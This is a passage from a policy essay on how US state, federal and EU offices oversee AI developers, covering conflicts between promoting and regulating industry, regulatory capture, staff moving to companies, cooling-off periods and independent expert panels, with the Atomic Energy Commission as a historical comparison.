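Banking's most useful lesson may be to look for risks that many companies share, as financial regulators learned to do in 2008. Mehta points out that a technique for getting around one laboratory's safeguards may work on similar systems elsewhere before any company's own review catches it. An office that reads every developer's incident reports could look for these shared risks, whereas each developer sees mainly its own reports.

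Hosting DIGIT at DFS could also renew conflict between the department and the attorney general's office. Fortune reported in 2023 that a cryptocurrency bill had exposed a rift between them, and the RAISE Act again divides the work between the two.

### Promoting an industry and policing it

Asrow named innovation as one of DFS's three priorities and expected DIGIT to strengthen New York's position as a state that invests in it. An office that both oversees developers and promotes innovation will sometimes have to choose between the two. For example, an official who presses a developer for details about a vague incident report it has just filed may seem to be endangering jobs if the developer also plans to open a laboratory in Brooklyn.

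The best-known American example is the Atomic Energy Commission, which a 1954 law required both to encourage civilian nuclear power and to regulate its safety. The commission promised cheap, safe power, and during the 1960s it promoted larger and larger reactors. In hearings that began in 1972, engineers from its own laboratories testified to doubts about the emergency cooling systems, and critics showed that managers had downplayed them.

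Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. Safety regulation went to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and research and development went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. Attitudes did not change immediately, partly because many of the same people kept doing the same work. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old promotional outlook still influenced the NRC.

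Separation also does not settle how cautious a regulator should be. The NRC's critics blame it for making nuclear power too slow and expensive to build, which itself harms health and the climate. In 2024 Congress told the commission to rewrite its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. An office that hears only about accidents may undervalue the benefits its rules prevent.

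The comparison fits some AI offices better than others. When the Commission organised the EU AI Office in 2024, it created one unit for AI safety and others for AI innovation and for excellence in robotics. That is close to the Atomic Energy Commission's arrangement, which Congress ended in 1974. CAISI is the federal government's main contact for the AI industry and now has "advancing innovation" in its name, but it has no power to punish, so it has less authority to compromise. The conflict is mildest at DIGIT, which has no money to invest in anyone's models, whereas the Atomic Energy Commission spent billions on reactors and weapons and staked its reputation on them.

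An economic mandate need not conflict with overseeing AI developers. An office that counts the jobs AI creates and destroys has no reason to want either number to be high, unless it is judged by the result. But a duty to increase growth or the use of AI gives an office a reason to avoid restrictions. For example, an office might have to raise the share of businesses using AI from 40% to 60% within two years, and also decide whether to restrict the most popular model. Each month of restriction would make it more likely to miss the target.

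An office responsible for protecting employment might have the opposite bias and exaggerate a model's safety risks because the model would replace a hundred thousand clerks. Both biases are reasons to give promotion and job protection to other departments. India's AI Governance and Economic Group plans for AI's effects on work under the ministry that promotes the technology, so it would face a conflict of interest if it gained power over companies.

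### Evidence of capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry repeatedly steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited a 2014 book on capture, say that anyone alleging it should show what the public interest required, that policy departed from it, and that the industry's efforts caused the departure. A lenient decision alone is weak evidence of capture, since the office may have been right, short of staff or under orders from a politician.

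By this standard, the strongest evidence of capture in AI comes from lawmaking. In New York, industry lobbied against independent audits, and the clause requiring them was dropped. If those audits would have served the public, there is a fair case that industry captured the legislation, though not DIGIT, which did not yet exist.

The federal government may soon give companies a more direct role in oversight. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the government has an accord on AI safety with six frontier developers, and that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation to write safety and security standards. American stockbrokers have had such a body for decades. It works fairly well, partly because the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Clayton once chaired, can reject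 its rules. No office has comparable authority over AI developers, and CAISI would struggle to check their standards on its budget of $10 million a year.

Staff also move between the offices and the companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of what became CAISI, later joined Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Benjamin Lawsky, the DFS superintendent who created the BitLicense for virtual currency businesses, left in 2015 to start a consultancy. In 2017 he joined the board of Ripple, a cryptocurrency company whose subsidiary DFS had licensed in 2016.

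These moves are legal and do not show that anyone favoured a future employer; much of the industry disliked Lawsky's rules. Former laboratory staff may be the strictest testers, because they know where a company would hide a weak result. But officials who share a background with the people they oversee may also share their habits of thought, and find the same risks acceptable without noticing that they have made a choice.

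There is evidence against capture too. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which a company that wanted a weak tester would be unlikely to do, though OpenAI may prefer a well-funded tester to a regulator. The government used export controls against Anthropic's models, and the EU AI Office sent formal requests to both OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI's silence could reflect deference to the industry, but the publicly known facts fit control by the White House at least as well. Rules about staff leaving for industry would not prevent White House control.

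### Cooling-off periods and outside panels

A cooling-off period limits what officials can do after they leave. New York bars former state employees from appearing before their old agency for two years and permanently bars them from working on matters they handled personally. They can still join a developer the day after they leave, as long as they don't work on those matters. A stricter rule would ban them from taking a job with a developer for a set period.

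The stricter rule could make recruitment much worse. Suppose an engineer could earn $600,000 at a laboratory and $150,000 at DIGIT. Two years in government would cost

2 × ($600,000 − $150,000) = $900,000

in lost pay. An unpaid year out of the industry afterwards would raise that to $1.5 million. The office would then get people who did not want to work at a laboratory, or whom no laboratory wanted. A better version would apply only to the few officials who decide cases and would pay them during the wait. One such official at $150,000 would take up about 1.4% of DIGIT's budget.

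Outside panels can supply expertise that an office cannot afford full time. Mehta proposes expert groups that are independent of the laboratories whose reports they receive. Government testers, academics and people from charities would sit alongside laboratory staff, who would rotate and step aside when a case involved their employer. Even then, there are so few developers that an engineer from one laboratory always has an interest in how the group treats a rival, and might gain from either a harsh decision or a lenient precedent. Laboratory staff should therefore explain the technology to the group and leave before it decides.

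A panel's advice also needs to be public, because a captured or frightened office will ignore it if it can do so in private. New York could require DIGIT to publish a panel's recommendations, with secrets removed, and to explain why it rejected any of them. Congress could set a deadline for CAISI to release at least a summary of its test results. A secretary could still dismiss the director, but would find it harder to suppress the findings.
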